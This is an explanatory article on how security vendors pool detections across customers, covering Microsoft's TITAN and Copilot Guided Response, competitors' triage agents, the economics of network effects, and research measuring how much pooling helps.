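# Pooled Detection in Security AI: Shared Protection and the Risk of Shared Error

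## How security vendors pool what they learn from many customers

In pooled detection, a computer-security vendor uses what it learns about attacks from one customer's machines and analysts to detect attacks on its other customers. This depends on the way vendors now deliver their products, as a single service, usually running in the vendor's data centers, to which thousands of organizations, called tenants, subscribe. Vendors offer pooling as a reason to buy, since each new tenant should make the others a little safer. But pooling can also spread one tenant's mistake, or an attacker's deliberate falsehood, to all the others. How much of either spreads depends on what information the vendor shares and the form in which it stores that information.

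### From telemetry to verdict

Most large organizations have a security operations center, a team of analysts who watch for intrusions and respond to them. The analysts rely on telemetry, the records that security software collects from machines, accounts and networks, such as which programs ran, who logged in and from where, and which addresses a laptop contacted. Nobody could read all of it, so detection rules scan it first and raise an alert when they find a match. A detection rule may be plain logic (twenty failed logins, then a successful one) or a statistical model. According to *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (Bono, Grana and Xu, 2024), software then groups related alerts into incidents, which analysts investigate and close. Incidents arrive much faster than a typical center can handle them. The paper cites an estimate that as many as 67% go unresolved,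 which largely explains why vendors want software to do the sorting, or triage.

An alert includes evidence, such as a file, a network address or the sender of an email. Evidence of an attack that other organizations can search for is called an indicator. A typical indicator is a file's fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, so identical files always have the same code. Indicators are the easiest thing to pool because a fingerprint identifies the same file on every network.

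Verdicts are harder to pool because analysts don't label them consistently. When analysts close an incident, they can grade it in one of three ways. A true positive is a real attack. A false positive means the detection rule mistook something innocent for the activity it looks for. A benign positive means the rule correctly spotted that activity, but it was harmless, as when a company hires testers to break into its own network. Freitas, Gharib and two Microsoft colleagues report in *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (2024) that benign positives have no standard definition and that analysts apply the label inconsistently, even within one center. Bono and his co-authors, also at Microsoft, use "false positive" for any suspicious behavior that turns out to be benign, which would include most benign positives.

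Benign positives are hard to pool because they usually depend on the customer's circumstances. An administrator's remote-control tool may be routine at one company and a sign of a break-in at another. Among the incidents that Freitas and Gharib used to train their system, customers had graded 46% as benign positives, 35% as false positives and 19% as true positives. The most common verdict was therefore also the one least likely to apply to other customers.

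### Three places to keep what one customer teaches

A vendor can add what it learns from one customer to a list or rule that every customer's software checks. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes one such system, Microsoft's TITAN, which serves hundreds of thousands of organizations. TITAN gives each file, address and email sender a reputation score from 0 (benign) to 1 (malicious), with 0.5 for unknown. Part of the starting score comes from counts across customers: organizations that have seen the item, organizations that identified it as a true positive, alerts involving it that analysts graded as true positives, and alerts they graded as false or benign positives. Microsoft keeps the weight of each count secret.

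The scores then spread through what the paper calls guilt by association. TITAN links items to the alerts in which they appeared, and those alerts to incidents and organizations. In each round, it replaces an item's score with the weighted average of its neighbors' scores. Items that started at 0.9 or above, or at 0.1 or below, keep their scores and pull their neighbors' scores toward their own. An unknown address that repeatedly appears alongside known malware therefore moves toward a score of 1, even though no analyst has judged it. TITAN takes in new telemetry every hour and removes old entries. In the published settings, network addresses expire after 12 hours and file fingerprints after a week. Microsoft does not disclose the values it uses in production.

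Vendors also pool what they learn in a shared model. Training adjusts a machine-learning model's weights, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs match the verdicts in the training data. Every customer then gets answers from the same weights. Someone can read and delete a single address on a list, but a wrong verdict learned in training has no separate entry to delete. The vendor usually has to retrain the model without that verdict, which is possible only if someone knows which verdict was wrong.

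Stored cases are the third place, and they have become more important with language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads an alert, retrieves more records and decides what to check next. Such an agent can search a collection of past incidents or written notes and read the closest matches before it answers. The lessons are stored in that text, so the model's weights don't change. An administrator can read an entry and delete it, and a new entry can take effect as soon as someone saves it. This counts as pooled detection if the vendor keeps a single collection for all tenants, but not if it keeps a separate one for each.

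### Copilot Guided Response, as published in 2024

Microsoft used all but the first of these in Copilot Guided Response, which it launched in April 2024 inside Defender XDR, its product for collecting alerts from computers, email, accounts and cloud services. Guided Response suggests a verdict on an incident, recommends an action to contain it and shows the analyst similar past incidents. Its design, which Freitas and Gharib published in unusual detail, pools data across customers for some of these functions and keeps each customer's data separate for another.

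To comply with privacy regulations, Microsoft runs a separate copy of the system in each geographic region, so a tenant shares its verdicts only with other tenants in its region. Every week, Microsoft retrains each copy from scratch on the region's recent alerts and the verdicts and containment actions that customers recorded. The system describes each alert with 67 numerical features and five categorical ones: the organization, the detection rule, the product that raised the alert, the type of threat and the severity.

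The model takes only numbers as input, so each category, such as an organization or a rule, becomes a column that holds a 1 or a 0. Some regions have up to 50,000 organization identifiers and more than 100,000 rules, which made the table too large for Microsoft's computers. The system therefore replaces any organization or rule that has fewer than ten alerts with a generic value. As a result, the model has no separate identifiers for the smallest tenants and treats them all as one customer.

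The system next merges alerts into incidents. Each incident takes the verdict that most of its alerts carry, with ties counted as true positives, and the system drops incidents that have no verdict. Two incidents belong to the same type if the same set of rules fired in both. For each combination of type and verdict, the system keeps at most 1,000 incidents, chosen at random. This cap was meant to save memory, but it also prevents one very common type of incident from dominating the training data. The cap applies regardless of which tenant the incidents came from, so a single busy tenant could supply most of the 1,000.

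The system then reduces the tens of thousands of columns to about 40 combined ones that preserve 95% of the variation in the data. It uses these to train a random forest, a collection of 100 to 400 decision trees that vote on the answer. A forest has no weights in the strict sense, because it stores what it has learned in the branching points of its trees, but the whole region still uses one set of learned numbers. Before a new model goes into service, Microsoft compares it with its predecessors on a single overall score that counts the three verdicts equally. The new score must be within a few percentage points of the earlier ones. Microsoft does not require an improvement, because customers keep adding products and rules, which is enough to move the score. This check should catch a general decline but could miss a decline in a handful of incident types.

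The organization column lets the pooled model learn, in principle, that a certain rule nearly always means a harmless test at one company and an attack elsewhere. Freitas and Gharib include it to capture the tendencies of individual security operations centers. How well it works is uncertain. They publish no comparison with the column removed, and reducing the data to 40 columns may well discard much of what is specific to a small tenant, since a column that is almost always 0 contributes very little variation.

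The forest examines new alerts every 15 minutes. It suggests a verdict only above a confidence level at which Microsoft expects nine in ten suggestions to be right, so some of the pooled verdicts that reach analysts will be wrong. A second forest recommends when to contain a user, isolate a machine or stop a virtual machine. It learns in the same weekly run from the actions that customers in the region took.

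The search for similar incidents covers only the analyst's own organization. The system keeps numerical summaries of past incidents for up to 180 days. For a new incident, it looks first for past incidents in which exactly the same rules fired, then for those with the closest summaries, and it shows the analyst at most five. Freitas and Gharib don't explain the restriction to one organization, but privacy is a plausible reason. A past incident names people, machines and files, so showing it to another company would itself be a breach, whereas a vote from a forest of decision trees reveals almost nothing about whose incidents shaped it. The restriction disadvantages smaller organizations with little history, for which the researchers found the matches less useful.

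### What has changed since, and what the newer agents learn from

The largest published change came in June 2025, when Microsoft connected TITAN to Guided Response (Zeevi, 2025, *Introducing TITAN-Powered Recommendations in Security Copilot Guided Response*). If an incident involves an address, a range of addresses, an email message or a sender that TITAN has marked as malicious, Guided Response now recommends a verdict and a way to contain the threat. Customer feedback is among TITAN's sources, and Zeevi writes that Microsoft uses an indicator found in one environment to protect others. Guided Response therefore uses pooled lists as well as the pooled model, and the lists run on an hourly cycle instead of the model's weekly one.

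According to its documentation as of April 2026, Microsoft still limits similar incidents to those within the customer's own organization. It now calls the middle verdict "informational" instead of "benign positive." Administrators can also now steer the recommendations by uploading their own response guidelines as PDF, Word or text files, as Microsoft's *Customize incident responses for your organization* explains. The current documentation is much vaguer about the weekly training than the 2024 paper. Microsoft writes that the feature learns "from previous investigations" but does not specify whose.

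Microsoft states in its compliance answers that it does not use customer data to train the general-purpose OpenAI models behind Security Copilot, its family of security assistants. That promise does not cover Microsoft's own security models. A privacy page from when the product was called Copilot for Security lists a setting that lets Microsoft capture a customer's data to build and validate those models, and describes data sharing as on by default.

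Microsoft's newer triage agent, the Security Alert Triage Agent, began as the Phishing Triage Agent and keeps a memory of lessons from analysts. It decides whether an alert is a true or a false positive and closes the false ones without waiting for an analyst. According to Microsoft's documentation of May 2026, an analyst who disagrees can explain why in ordinary language. The agent turns the explanation into a "lesson", checks it for relevance and for conflict with earlier feedback, and shows it to the analyst, who decides whether to save it. The agent then applies saved lessons to similar alerts. This feedback process works only for email alerts. Administrators can reject a lesson later, and removing the agent deletes all feedback.

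Microsoft presents the feature as a way to teach the agent "your organization's context" and does not mention passing lessons to other tenants. Its sample lessons would be of little use to them anyway. In one, onboarding emails for contractors should go only to addresses that begin with "v-". However, installing the agent automatically turns on a connection to Microsoft's threat intelligence, which is shared.

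CrowdStrike, a large vendor of software that protects individual computers, drew on its own analysts' work to build Charlotte AI Detection Triage, an agent that grades alerts and recommends responses. CrowdStrike (2025) wrote that it had trained the system on millions of real triage decisions and developed it with Falcon Complete, the service in which its analysts handle detections for customers. An executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Charlotte AI Detection Triage Aims to Boost SOC Efficiency* (2025) said that the Falcon Complete team had reviewed and annotated the detections by hand. Alerts from many customers are thus judged by one employer's staff, who presumably follow common standards. A customer's analyst who mislabels an incident has no obvious way to affect training data of that kind, but a habitual error by the Falcon Complete team would reach every customer.

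SentinelOne, a competitor, has gone further toward pooling the cases themselves. According to the trade outlet Techzine, its agent, Purple AI, gives each alert a similarity score that draws on results from other customers worldwide, and a high score means that those customers also judged similar alerts to be threats. SentinelOne's product page for Purple AI also describes a "Community Verdict", which the company trained on investigations by its managed service and which analysts around the world continue to refine. On the same page, SentinelOne says it never uses customer data to train models. Both statements can be true if the company does not count an analyst's verdict as customer data, or does not count comparison with stored cases as training, but it does not explain which it means.

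## The claim that one customer's detection protects every customer

Vendors usually argue for pooled detection by claiming that what they learn from one customer protects the others. In its July 2025 *Frequently Asked Questions*, eSentire told its more than 2,000 customers that "an attack on one customer strengthens the defenses for all." CrowdStrike writes on its website that "the power of the network effect makes other users safer." ExtraHop, which sells network-monitoring software, makes the strongest claim of the three, stating in its *Collective Threat Analysis FAQ* that its "entire customer base is automatically and immediately protected" from each threat it newly identifies.

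None of the three vendors backs its claim with a measurement. eSentire says it adds 200 new protections a day, and CrowdStrike says it processes about 6 trillion events a week, but these figures measure the vendors' own work. They don't show how many customers escaped an attack because another customer had faced it first.

### Three claims in one sentence

The simplest reading of the claim is that the vendor shares a specific finding with all its customers. In an example from ExtraHop, devices on several customers' networks open reverse SSH tunnels, connections that let an outside machine reach back into the network, to the same suspicious address. ExtraHop's researchers investigate the address, find a server that attackers use to control infected machines, and update the software at every connected customer. Such a finding is precise and can reach customers within minutes, but it helps only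 against what it names, such as that server.

A vendor may also mean that its shared model improves as more customers supply data. ExtraHop lists this as a separate benefit, which includes observing how ordinary behavior differs between industries, regions and network sizes. A model can recognize an attack that resembles earlier ones without matching them exactly. But it learns slowly, and a customer hit by a new kind of attack adds only one example to a very large set.

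Analysts also learn from the break-ins they investigate, so experience at hundreds of companies should help them handle the next one better, even if the vendor never copies data between customers. CrowdStrike says its threat hunters, analysts who search customers' systems for attackers that the software missed, draw on attack data from all its customers. A vendor loses this experience when its analysts leave, which may be why eSentire advertises that it keeps 96% of its analysts and that they stay six years on average.

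The same slogan can therefore describe quite different methods. eSentire says that it uses other companies' general-purpose AI models and that customer data does not train them, so its promise depends on relayed findings and experience. CrowdStrike makes all three claims, but two of them are in tension. It says its machine-learning models keep blocking future threats without updates, and the more often that is true, the less a customer gains from another customer's warning.

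### Network effects, learning from data and economies of scale

The term "network effect" comes from economics, where it has a narrower meaning than security vendors give it. Broadly, a service has a network effect if existing users gain when another user joins. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright, in *Data-enabled learning* (2021), reserve the ordinary sense for services whose users want to interact or trade with one another. A video-game console, for example, is worth more to its owner when friends buy the same one. Security products don't fit this sense because customers don't subscribe to them to interact with other customers.

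Security vendors mean something closer to what Hagiu and Wright call data-enabled learning, in which a company improves its product by studying data from its customers. This creates a network effect only if data from some customers improves the product for others. A thermostat that learns one household's habits gets better only for that household. Much of what a security product learns is also specific to one customer, such as which administrator logs in at three in the morning and which remote-control tool the IT department uses. The same is true of Microsoft's search for similar incidents, which looks only at the customer's own history.

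Relayed findings fit Hagiu and Wright's concept of data-enabled learning less neatly, because they exclude cases where users share information directly, as in restaurant reviews. A warning passed almost unchanged from one customer to the rest looks much like a review, except that the vendor writes it and the customers never meet.

Hagiu and Wright argue that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, and several of their reasons apply here. A competitor with few customers can buy data instead. In *Is knowledge power?* (2021), they mention spam filters, whose makers can acquire user data fairly cheaply, which helps explain why dozens of companies sell them. Data also goes stale, and security data does so faster than most. Even a large store of old addresses protects nobody, so a list such as TITAN's needs constant refilling.

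They also point out that a modest amount of data often yields most of the value, except in products where rare cases matter a great deal. A driver-assistance system may reach 90% accuracy fairly quickly but need far more driving to reach 99.99%, and those last few points save lives. Security is probably another exception. A product that catches every common virus but misses one unusual break-in may still leave its customer with a ruinous loss, so a large customer base could remain useful for detecting rare attacks long after it has stopped helping with common ones.

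Economies of scale are also different from network effects, but easy to mistake for them. A detection rule costs about as much to write for 20 customers as for 2,000, so a large vendor can spread its costs and afford more researchers. Its customers benefit even if it learns nothing from any of them, for example because the researchers study malware samples bought on the open market. In the model in Hagiu and Wright's (2020) *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, learning from data raises what customers are willing to pay without changing the cost of serving them. A buyer can distinguish the two by asking whether a given protection began with another customer's data. If it didn't, it isn't a case of one customer's detection protecting others, though the vendor's size may still be a good reason to buy.

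### Four premises

For one customer's detection to protect another, four things have to be true.

One customer's detection protects the others only if attackers reuse something the vendor can recognize, such as a server, a file or a sequence of steps. Some of these are much easier to change than others. Changing a single character in a file gives it a new fingerprint, but a group that has always broken in by the same route may need weeks to find another.

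If the first ten victims all miss an attack, there is no detection to share with other customers. A larger customer base helps most directly with this first detection, because more victims means more chances that one of them notices.

One customer's detection protects another only if the warning arrives before the attack does. The delay includes the time the first victim takes to notice the attack, the time an analyst or a machine takes to reach a verdict, and the time the vendor takes to distribute it. Vendors like to advertise the distribution time, which is often the shortest.

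Finally, the finding has to be right for the other customers, and a benign positive often isn't. Pooling sometimes helps with this too. ExtraHop describes a coffee shop whose badly configured website contacts an outside analytics server every 30 seconds, much as infected machines report to their controllers. Once ExtraHop can see the server's name and address, it can better judge whether the traffic goes to a known malicious source and spare its customers a false alarm.

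The last two premises are hard to satisfy together. A vendor can make a finding more reliable by waiting for a second customer to report it, but some of the customers it meant to warn will be attacked while it waits.

All of the premises apply to relayed findings. A shared model doesn't need exact reuse because it responds to similarity, and an experienced analyst needs even less similarity. But both need time to learn, and both depend on someone having judged the earlier attacks correctly.

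### What the first victim's warning is worth

If all four premises hold, a little arithmetic gives the most that relaying can achieve. Suppose a campaign, meaning a series of attacks by the same people with the same tools, hits *m* customers of one vendor, one after another and in random order. The first customer gets no warning, because nobody else at that vendor has seen the attack. Suppose that customer detects it, and that the vendor's warning reaches all the others in time and stops the attack there. One customer out of *m* suffers and *m* − 1 escape, so the share protected is

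(*m* − 1) / *m*

The share protected is 0 if the campaign hits only one of the vendor's customers, 50% if it hits two, 90% if it hits ten and 99% if it hits a hundred. The formula is an illustration, and its assumptions favor the vendor. The random order of attack affects only who bears the loss. If attackers always begin with the richest target, the share protected stays the same, but the richest customer gets nothing from the pool.

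Going from *m* to *m* + 1 customers hit raises the share by 1 / (*m*(*m* + 1)). The second customer adds 50 percentage points, the eleventh a little under one point, and the 101st about a hundredth of a point. So a company has a strong reason to join a pool that many campaigns already pass through, but hardly any reason to care whether the pool grows after that. CrowdStrike's statement that each customer makes the others safer can be true even if the gain is tiny.

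The important number is *m*, the number of the vendor's customers that a campaign hits, which can be small even for a very large vendor. If a campaign hits 200 organizations and 1% of them are the vendor's customers, *m* is 2. If 5% are, *m* is 10. Even for a vendor with 50,000 customers, *m* is 1 if the attackers chose only one of them.

If only a fraction *r* of the later customers are warned before the attack reaches them, the share protected falls to *r*(*m* − 1) / *m*, which can never exceed *r*, however many customers the vendor has. If half the warnings arrive in time, 45% of customers are protected in a campaign that targets ten, and 49.5% in one that targets a hundred. Raising *r* from 0.5 to 0.6 in the ten-customer campaign adds nine points, twice the 4.5 points gained from the tenfold increase in customers. Past a fairly small size, warning customers faster therefore protects a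 larger share of them than adding more customers does.

The first victim may also fail to notice the attack. Suppose each victim detects it with probability *d*, independently of the others, and warnings are again instant. The customer in position *k* is unprotected if all *k* − 1 customers before it missed the attack, which has probability (1 − *d*)^(*k* − 1). Summing over all *m* customers gives the expected number unprotected, (1 − (1 − *d*)^*m*) / *d*. If only one victim in ten notices a stealthy attack, the pool needs to be far larger to help much.

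| Customers hit (*m*) | First victim detects, all warnings in time | First victim detects, half of warnings in time | One victim in ten detects, all warnings in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 10 | 90% | 45% | 35% |
| 100 | 99% | 49.5% | 90% |

Going from ten customers to a hundred adds nine percentage points for an attack that everyone notices and 55 for the stealthy one. This larger gain is another form of the exception for rare cases, and it is the best arithmetical argument for a very large pool.

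### Phishing, ransomware and malware built for one victim

In mass phishing, attackers send deceptive emails to thousands of organizations, so *m* is enormous and at least one recipient is likely to report the message. But the warning may come too late for many customers. If the attackers spread their emails evenly over an hour and the vendor's warning goes out 30 minutes after the first one, half the customers already have the message. Doubling the number of customers wouldn't change that unless it also brought an earlier report. The warning can still help customers whose staff haven't yet opened the email. Attackers can also give every recipient a different link, in which case the vendor has to find something they didn't vary, such as the server behind the links.

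The claim is stronger for a ransomware group that reuses its tools. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand payment, and the more damaging attacks involve people working their way through one network over days or weeks. The group may hit only five of a vendor's customers in a season, so a detection at the first can protect at most the other four, or 80%, but the gaps between attacks give the vendor time to investigate and warn them. Their protection then depends almost entirely on what information the vendor shares. A fingerprint of the ransomware file is useless if the group rebuilds the file for each victim, but the address of a server it keeps using, or a description of how it disables backups, could protect the other four.

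Relaying a detection does nothing against malware built for one victim, because *m* is 1. Spies with a single target have good reason to use such malware. The vendor's other two claims may still hold, since a model trained on many attacks might flag the new program and an experienced analyst might recognize the behavior around it. Those benefits are harder to check, and a customer who mainly fears such attackers should give the slogan little weight.

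### IronNet and the problem of starting small

Since the formula gives nothing at *m* = 1 and only half at *m* = 2, a new vendor of pooled detection has little to offer its earliest customers. It needs enough customers to make the pool worth joining. IronNet, which retired general Keith Alexander founded in 2014 after running the US National Security Agency, built its business around this problem. Its IronDome product shared anonymized alerts among the members of a community, such as the companies in one industry or supply chain, and showed them how analysts elsewhere had rated similar threats.

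IronNet planned to win one large "cornerstone" customer and then recruit its suppliers and peers. This was sensible because a community needs members whom the same attackers are likely to hit. A dozen electricity companies might have a higher *m* for some campaigns than a thousand unrelated firms. IronNet also recognized that companies are generally reluctant to share sensitive security information, and that its products would work less well if too few shared it.

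IronNet remained small next to competing vendors. In April 2022 it reported that it had added 61 customers in a year. It closed in September 2023, having run out of sources of funding and dismissed its remaining employees, SecurityWeek reported. The next month it filed for bankruptcy with $77,000 in assets and $33.8 million in debts, according to Bloomberg Law's *IronNet, Cyber Firm Once Run by Ex-Spy Chief, Files Bankruptcy* (2023).

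IronNet's case fits the idea that collective defense fails below a certain size, but it doesn't test that idea, because nobody can separate the effect of too few members from the company's many other troubles. Technical.ly reported that IronNet went public in 2021 by merging with a shell company, that a 2022 lawsuit accused Alexander of misleading investors about contracts and revenue, and that the company laid off about 35% of its staff that September after huge losses. An Associated Press investigation of October 2024, which SecurityWeek carried, found people who blamed questionable business practices and subpar products. An analyst quoted by Channel Futures called collective defense a "fascinating concept." As of June 2026, IronNet still listed its Collective Defense Platform on its website.

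Established vendors avoid much of the difficulty by making pooling part of the service. One ExtraHop product lets customers choose whether to send the company the outside addresses and domain names linked to suspicious behavior. In its cloud product, customers cannot turn this sharing off. By default, ExtraHop also encrypts anything that might identify a person or device on the customer's own network, using a key it does not hold, which removes one reason to object to sharing.

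### Sharing between organizations

The idea that one organization's work can protect others has lately spread well beyond vendors' marketing. On August 27, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies, including CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). In the letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, hosted on OpenAI's website, the signatories write that sharing tools, practical knowledge and verified fixes "lets one organization's work help protect many others," and ask security companies and governments to share threat intelligence.

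Only part of this protection comes from detection. A fix for a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs it, even if no one has been attacked yet.

Sharing threat intelligence between organizations is closer to pooled detection, and it can provide warnings that no single vendor could. If a campaign hits ten organizations, each the customer of a different vendor, then *m* is 1 for every vendor and none can warn anybody. If the vendors share what they detect, *m* becomes 10 and the ceiling rises from 0 to 90%, or to 45% if half the warnings arrive in time.

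Some vendors already do this through the Cyber Threat Alliance, an association whose members exchange indicators and unpublished research. Trinity Cyber, a company that inspects internet traffic for attacks, contributes several thousand indicators a week, according to Brown (2026), its vice president of threat analysis, in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*. Brown stresses that whoever receives a finding must still understand the evidence, its limits and its relevance to their own defenses. This review takes time, which lowers *r*, but it also lets the recipient reject a finding that is wrong or irrelevant. Within a single vendor's pool, the system can apply one customer's finding to all the others before anyone at those customers has reviewed it.

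## How much pooled detection has been measured to help

Researchers have tested the argument for pooling mostly one premise at a time, and mostly between 2015 and 2022. They have measured how quickly attacks move between victims, how often a malicious file appears twice, how much two sources of threat intelligence overlap, and whether shared data improves predictions for each organization. Microsoft has also published detailed results for its pooled products, but these come from its own researchers, who never compared a pooled system with an unpooled one.

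### Hours to the second victim

Verizon, a telecommunications company that also investigates break-ins, reported in 2015 on how quickly attacks spread between organizations. According to FedScoop's *3 public sector takeaways from Verizon's data breach report*, 75% of attacks spread from the first victim to the second within 24 hours, and more than 40% did so in less than an hour. Widup, who presented the findings for Verizon, concluded that defenders had to close the gap between how fast they share information and how fast attacks spread.

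On those figures, a warning sent an hour after the first attack would have come too late for more than 40% of second victims, and a warning sent after a day would have come too late for three-quarters of them. Later victims had more time, so the fraction warned in time would have been higher in a campaign that hit many organizations. If only two of a campaign's 200 victims are the vendor's customers, the time between the attacks on those two will usually be much longer than the time between the campaign's first two attacks, so a small pool gives the vendor more time to warn its customers, though it can help fewer of them.

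Verizon's figures are 11 years old. Brown, writing in September 2026, cites an assessment by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers already use AI to do reconnaissance and generate malware. Both uses would tend to shorten the gap and make each attack easier to vary, though Brown doesn't measure either effect.

### Files that turn up only once

The best evidence on reuse comes from the makers of Norton antivirus software, whose users can volunteer data about the programs on their computers. Li, Roundy and colleagues (2017), in *Large-Scale Identification of Malicious Singleton Files*, studied billions of program files from 100 million machines. They called a file a singleton if it appeared on only one machine, and they counted any altered copy as a different file. The share of known malware files that were singletons rose from 75% in 2012 to 86% in 2015.

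A shared list of fingerprints does nothing against a file that appears on only one machine. The share of files that appear at only one *organization* must be at least as high, because it also includes files that spread to, say, 30 machines inside one company and never reach another. Sharing the fingerprints of those files doesn't help other companies either.

The 86% also overstates the problem because it counts files, not infections. A file that infects 10,000 machines counts the same as a file that infects one. Among 800 malware families (groups of related malicious programs), Li and colleagues found that 31% spread only as singletons and produced more than 80% of all malicious singletons. Another 60% never produced a singleton. Fingerprints could therefore still work against most families, while a minority produced new files by the thousand.

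The same paper includes some of the best evidence that a shared model helps where a shared list fails. The researchers trained a model on 200,000 malicious and 16 million harmless singletons, using features such as a file's size and the operating-system functions it calls. After they filtered out the most obviously harmless files, the model caught 92% of the remaining malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.4% of harmless ones. None of these files had appeared on any machine before, so the model must have relied on their resemblance to files it was trained on.

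But harmless singletons outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to 1, largely because ordinary software often compiles itself afresh on each computer. If the 1.4% false-alarm rate held for all of them, then for every 100 malicious files the model would catch 92 and raise 112 false alarms on the 8,000 harmless ones. A vendor would need more evidence than such a model provides before blocking a file for every customer.

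### Stairwell's objection and the reply

Stairwell, which sells private malware analysis as an alternative to shared databases, argues that altered files defeat crowdsourced verdicts altogether. An attacker whose program has been caught will switch to a variant with a new fingerprint that nobody has submitted anywhere. An analyst who looks it up gets no result and may take that as a sign that the file is safe. Stairwell publishes no measurement of how often this happens, but the singleton figures make it plausible.

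Stairwell mainly criticizes public services where anyone, including the attacker, can look up a file. A security vendor's closed pool is harder for attackers to watch. Stairwell concedes that crowdsourced detection works well against mass-distributed malware. Its product compares a customer's files with both the customer's private store and Stairwell's malware collection, so customers benefit from malware found elsewhere even if they don't contribute their own.

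The usual reply is that other traces of an attack outlast its files. SecurityWeek's undated opinion column *Threat Intelligence is Not Intellectual Property* acknowledges that signatures for specific files are not nearly enough, but notes that an entire campaign or group often uses the same control server address. Addresses go stale quickly, so this helps only for a short time.

What attackers do once they are inside should change more slowly than the files they use. Verizon's *Data breach digest* reported that 12 scenarios accounted for more than 60% of the company's investigations over the previous three years, which supports the view that behavior recurs even when the files don't. But a scenario is a broad category, and knowing that many break-ins follow the same outline is not enough to write a rule that detects the next one without flagging ordinary administrators. Brown also values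 shared research on how attacks work, but offers no figure for how many attacks that research has stopped.

### How little two sources have in common

Researchers have only indirectly measured how many attacks a single pool detects, by comparing different providers' threat intelligence. Widup reported that the major public feeds overlapped by less than 3%.

Paid services also overlap little, even on the same attackers. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman et al., 2020) compared two leading vendors on 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track, and found an average overlap of only 2.5% to 4.0% between their indicators. When both vendors listed the same indicator, the second listed it a month after the first on average, which is far too late if most attacks reach a second victim within a day. Across all the data in the two feeds, the overlap was at most 13%, according to the researchers'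 summary, *Commercial threat intelligence*.

Overlap can give a rough estimate of coverage. If two vendors draw independently from one large set of genuine indicators, the share of the first vendor's list that the second also holds estimates how much of the whole set the second one sees. On that reasoning, each vendor saw only a few percent of the traces these groups left. The estimate would be too low if the vendors specialized in different regions or industries, and it means little if many of the listed indicators were wrong. Still, the researchers also concluded that coverage was very limited. *Reading the Tea leaves* (2019), a broader comparison of public and commercial feeds, likewise found significant limitations in using them for their stated purpose.

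Low overlap weakens any vendor's suggestion that its own pool is large enough, but strengthens the case for sharing between vendors. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) examined what a new pool adds, using the blocklist of the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer community that shared suspicious web domains early in the pandemic. Existing abuse-detection services had already flagged 58.4% of the domains when the coalition listed them, but only 25.1% of those related to COVID-19. The community was most useful on a sudden theme that established services hadn't caught up with. The new entries were a gain only to the extent that they were malicious, since a careless contributor can also list domains that nobody else does.

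### Pooled data against an organization's own

Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018), in *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, made the direct comparison that studies of overlap leave out. They used 15 days of logs from May 2015, which 70 organizations had volunteered to DShield, a service that collects firewall records. For each organization, they used five days of records to predict which blocks of internet addresses would attack it on the sixth, checked the prediction, and then moved the window forward a day.

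The baseline used only the organization's own log and gave recent days the most weight. The main pooled method, which other researchers had designed, looked for other organizations that the same attackers had hit at about the same time, and added addresses that had attacked those organizations.

Pooling nearly doubled the number of correct predictions, the only measure earlier researchers had used, but it also increased false positives 5- to 50-fold, depending on how many similar organizations the method consulted. An organization could expect about 18 of every 100 addresses predicted from its own records to attack the next day, compared with 8 of every 100 predicted by the pooled method.

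Melis and colleagues gave each method an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the method catches most attackers and few of its predictions are wrong.

| Data used for the prediction | Correct predictions | False positives | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization's own records | baseline | baseline | 0.26 |
| Pooled records of similar organizations | up to 99% more | 5- to 50-fold increase | 0.14 |
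| Only the attacks that closely similar organizations have in common | 27% more | 33% more | 0.30 |

The last row shows the researchers' own method. Each organization exchanged records with about six close matches, and only about addresses that both had already seen. The gain was small, since the organizations' own records scored between 0.26 and 0.28 depending on the sample. The gain also applied to only about a third of the cases, because the researchers left out organizations with no close match. A version that included every organization scored 0.27.

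This result fits poorly with the vendors' slogan. The sharing that improved accuracy gave organizations more information about attackers they had already met, so it couldn't have warned them about new addresses. When sharing did bring new addresses, it also brought so many irrelevant ones that the organizations would have done better alone, at least by this score.

The score may understate how useful the predictions were, however, because Melis and colleagues counted a prediction as false if the address did not attack that organization the next day, even if it was malicious and attacking others. Blocking such an address does little harm. The organizations also contributed raw sightings that no analyst had checked for mistakes, and 2015 firewall logs are a poor stand-in for the data of a modern product that monitors accounts, email and running programs.

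The benefit also depends heavily on the sample. In an earlier experiment on DShield data, Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (*Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, 2015) reported that prediction improved by up to 105% and false positives fell when just 1% of the possible pairs of organizations collaborated. When Melis and colleagues rebuilt that system and ran it on their own sample, correct predictions rose by 13%.

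### What Microsoft's accuracy figures show

The most detailed figures for a shared model come from Copilot Guided Response. Freitas and Gharib tested it in 12 regions on the fifth of graded incidents they had kept out of training. On average, 87% of the verdicts it suggested were right (its precision), and it correctly identified 86% of the incidents that customers had given each verdict. In service, where the confidence rule holds back doubtful suggestions, the system covers 41% of incidents. The paper's summary reports the 87% and the 41% together, but the first comes from the held-out test and the second from live use.

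Average precision also doesn't show how often the model makes the most dangerous mistake, which is dismissing a real attack. In one region, customers had graded 1,149 of the 9,160 test incidents as real attacks, and the model labeled 220 of those (19%) harmless or false alarms. The researchers describe this mistake as rare, at 2.4%, but that is its share of all incidents. The confidence rule presumably suppresses many of these errors in service, but the paper doesn't report how many.

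Freitas and Gharib did not set out to measure what pooling contributes, and their results can't show it. They explicitly chose not to evaluate alternative designs, and they trained no model on a single customer's incidents for comparison. They also divided the incidents by verdict and not by customer, so most customers in the test had probably contributed training data as well, and results might be worse for a new customer.

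Microsoft keeps only one function within each organization, the retrieval of similar past incidents, and it also did well. Microsoft security researchers judged 94% of a sample of the retrieved incidents relevant. Finding a relevant precedent is easier than reaching a verdict, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the one for verdicts, but a customer's own history holds much of what an analyst needs.

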